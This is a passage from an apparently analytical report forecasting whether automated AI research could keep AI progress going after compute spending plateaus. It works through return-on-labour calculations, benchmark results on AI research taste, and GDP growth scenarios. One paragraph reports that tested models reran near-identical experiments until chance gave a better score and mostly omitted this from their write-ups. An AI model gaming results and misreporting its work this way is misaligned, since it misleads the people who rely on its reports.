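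The model also leaves out experimental compute. A rough calculation with Greenblatt's formula suggests that the omission matters a lot. If staff grew 2.4× a year and research compute 3.55×, total research input grew by 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.27 = 1.04 in logs. Efficiency growth of 0.92 then implies a return of 0.88 on labour and compute combined. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, so the return falls to 0.55 × 0.88, or 0.49.

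| Return on fixed chips | Algorithms improve 2.5× a year | Algorithms improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 1.07 | 2.1 |
| Experiments matter too | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Experiments matter, but better algorithms make them cheaper | 0.88 | 1.7 |

The last row covers experiments such as training a small model to a given ability, which need less compute as algorithms improve. Better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments at the full scale of a frontier model, which have to use about as much as the real training run. The real situation probably falls between the last two rows. In that case, self-sustaining progress looks unlikely if the pooled estimate is right, but quite possible if Ho and colleagues are right.

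Automated research could also soften a slowdown without sustaining itself. If AI does all the research labour, the number of AI researchers grows with both the efficiency of the algorithms and the number of chips. With the return of 0.88, and with experiments that don't get cheaper:

> growth of algorithms = 0.88 × [0.55 × (growth of algorithms + growth of compute) + 0.45 × growth of compute]

Solving this equation gives a log growth rate for algorithms about 1.7 times that of compute. If compute grows 1.4× a year after spending levels off, algorithms improve about 1.8× a year. A time horizon that used to double every 7 months would double about every 17 months, compared with 26 months in the earlier projection. If algorithms had instead been improving sixfold a year, the same equation would give growth so fast that the level of spending would hardly matter.

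### How well AI does AI research today

All of this assumes that AI can do a researcher's whole job, including deciding which experiments to run, which matters most when chips are scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from coding skill. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single H100, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. The best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

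Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that baseline, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. If the same trend held in frontier research, better choices of experiment would have the same effect as a 16-fold increase in experimental compute each year, a far larger increase than labs have been able to buy.

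There are good reasons to doubt that automated research could replace more spending. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so newer models mainly reach a good result sooner. The tasks also come with fast, clear scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. A multiplier of two also means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which doesn't necessarily mean a lab could get the same results with half as many chips.

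None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent a new component.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 chip-hours to invent a training technique, without internet access. Human researchers had recently published the target method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither of the tested models had seen it.

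GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, while Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and mostly left this out of their write-ups. A lab that used such models as researchers would need people to check every result. The human method was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, yet they still fell short of it. This evidence covers one problem and a handful of models, but the problem is closer than tuning to the work that a software-driven explosion would need.

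AI is much better at improving methods that already exist:

- In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6.
- Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.
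- An agent working on another small model tried about 700 changes in two days. It kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11 percent.

*An Apple Picking Model for AI R and D* compares research to picking apples from a tree. AI can quickly pick everything within its reach, but then can't pick more until it can reach higher. On this view, a new model brings a burst of improvements that soon runs out. Progress would sustain itself only if those improvements made the next model capable enough to find many more.

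Models are improving quickly, and tests from mid-2026 may already understate their abilities. Anthropic expects the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI to strengthen. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress could speed up even without much larger training runs as AI takes on more algorithmic research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### How much faster the economy would have to grow

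AI could also raise the ceiling on spending. A constant share of a faster-growing economy pays for more compute every year. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year and horizons doubled every 7 months before the slowdown, the effect is as follows:

| GDP growth after inflation | Growth in research compute | Doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.44× | 24 months |
| 7% | 1.50× | 22 months |
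| 10% | 1.54× | 21 months |
| 30% | 1.82× | 15 months |
| 154% | 3.55× | 7 months |

Even if the whole world's economy grew about 10 percent a year, as China's did in its fastest decades, the doubling time would shorten by less than four months. GDP would have to grow about 35 percent a year for compute to keep even half of its old log growth rate.

Faster GDP growth would also delay the point at which AI investment reaches its ceiling as a share of GDP. Doubling the time until then would require GDP to grow about 22 percent a year if AI spending grows 1.44× a year, or 44 percent if spending doubles each year. These figures are the same for any ceiling. They assume the faster growth starts now, because growth that speeds up after spending has levelled off comes too late to delay the ceiling.

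The ceiling on AI investment could also rise as a share of GDP. If AI did more of the economy's work, it would bring in more revenue, and companies could justify investing a larger share of output in it. But each rise is a one-time gain. Doubling the share would double the compute that labs can buy, as much as about two years of growth would add at 1.4× a year, or less than seven months at the old pace.

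Automation could let the same share of GDP buy more computing. Buildings and power supply make up about a third of the cost of a data centre, so if robots halved the cost of both, a dollar would buy 20 percent more computing, a one-time gain. Faster improvement in chips would help much more. If AI doubled the pace at which their price-performance improves, from 1.4× to 1.96× a year, research compute would grow about 2× a year with ordinary economic growth, and horizons would double every 13 months. That is a bigger effect than 30 percent GDP growth would have. Restoring research compute growth to 3.55× a year would require price-performance to improve 3.45× a year.

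Hardware improves more slowly than algorithms, however, because new chip factories and new chip technology take years, while a new algorithm can spread through a lab in weeks. AI could design better chips for existing factories sooner, but companies would still have to make and install them. If spending levels off before 2030, most of the help from automated chip making would come several years into the slowdown.
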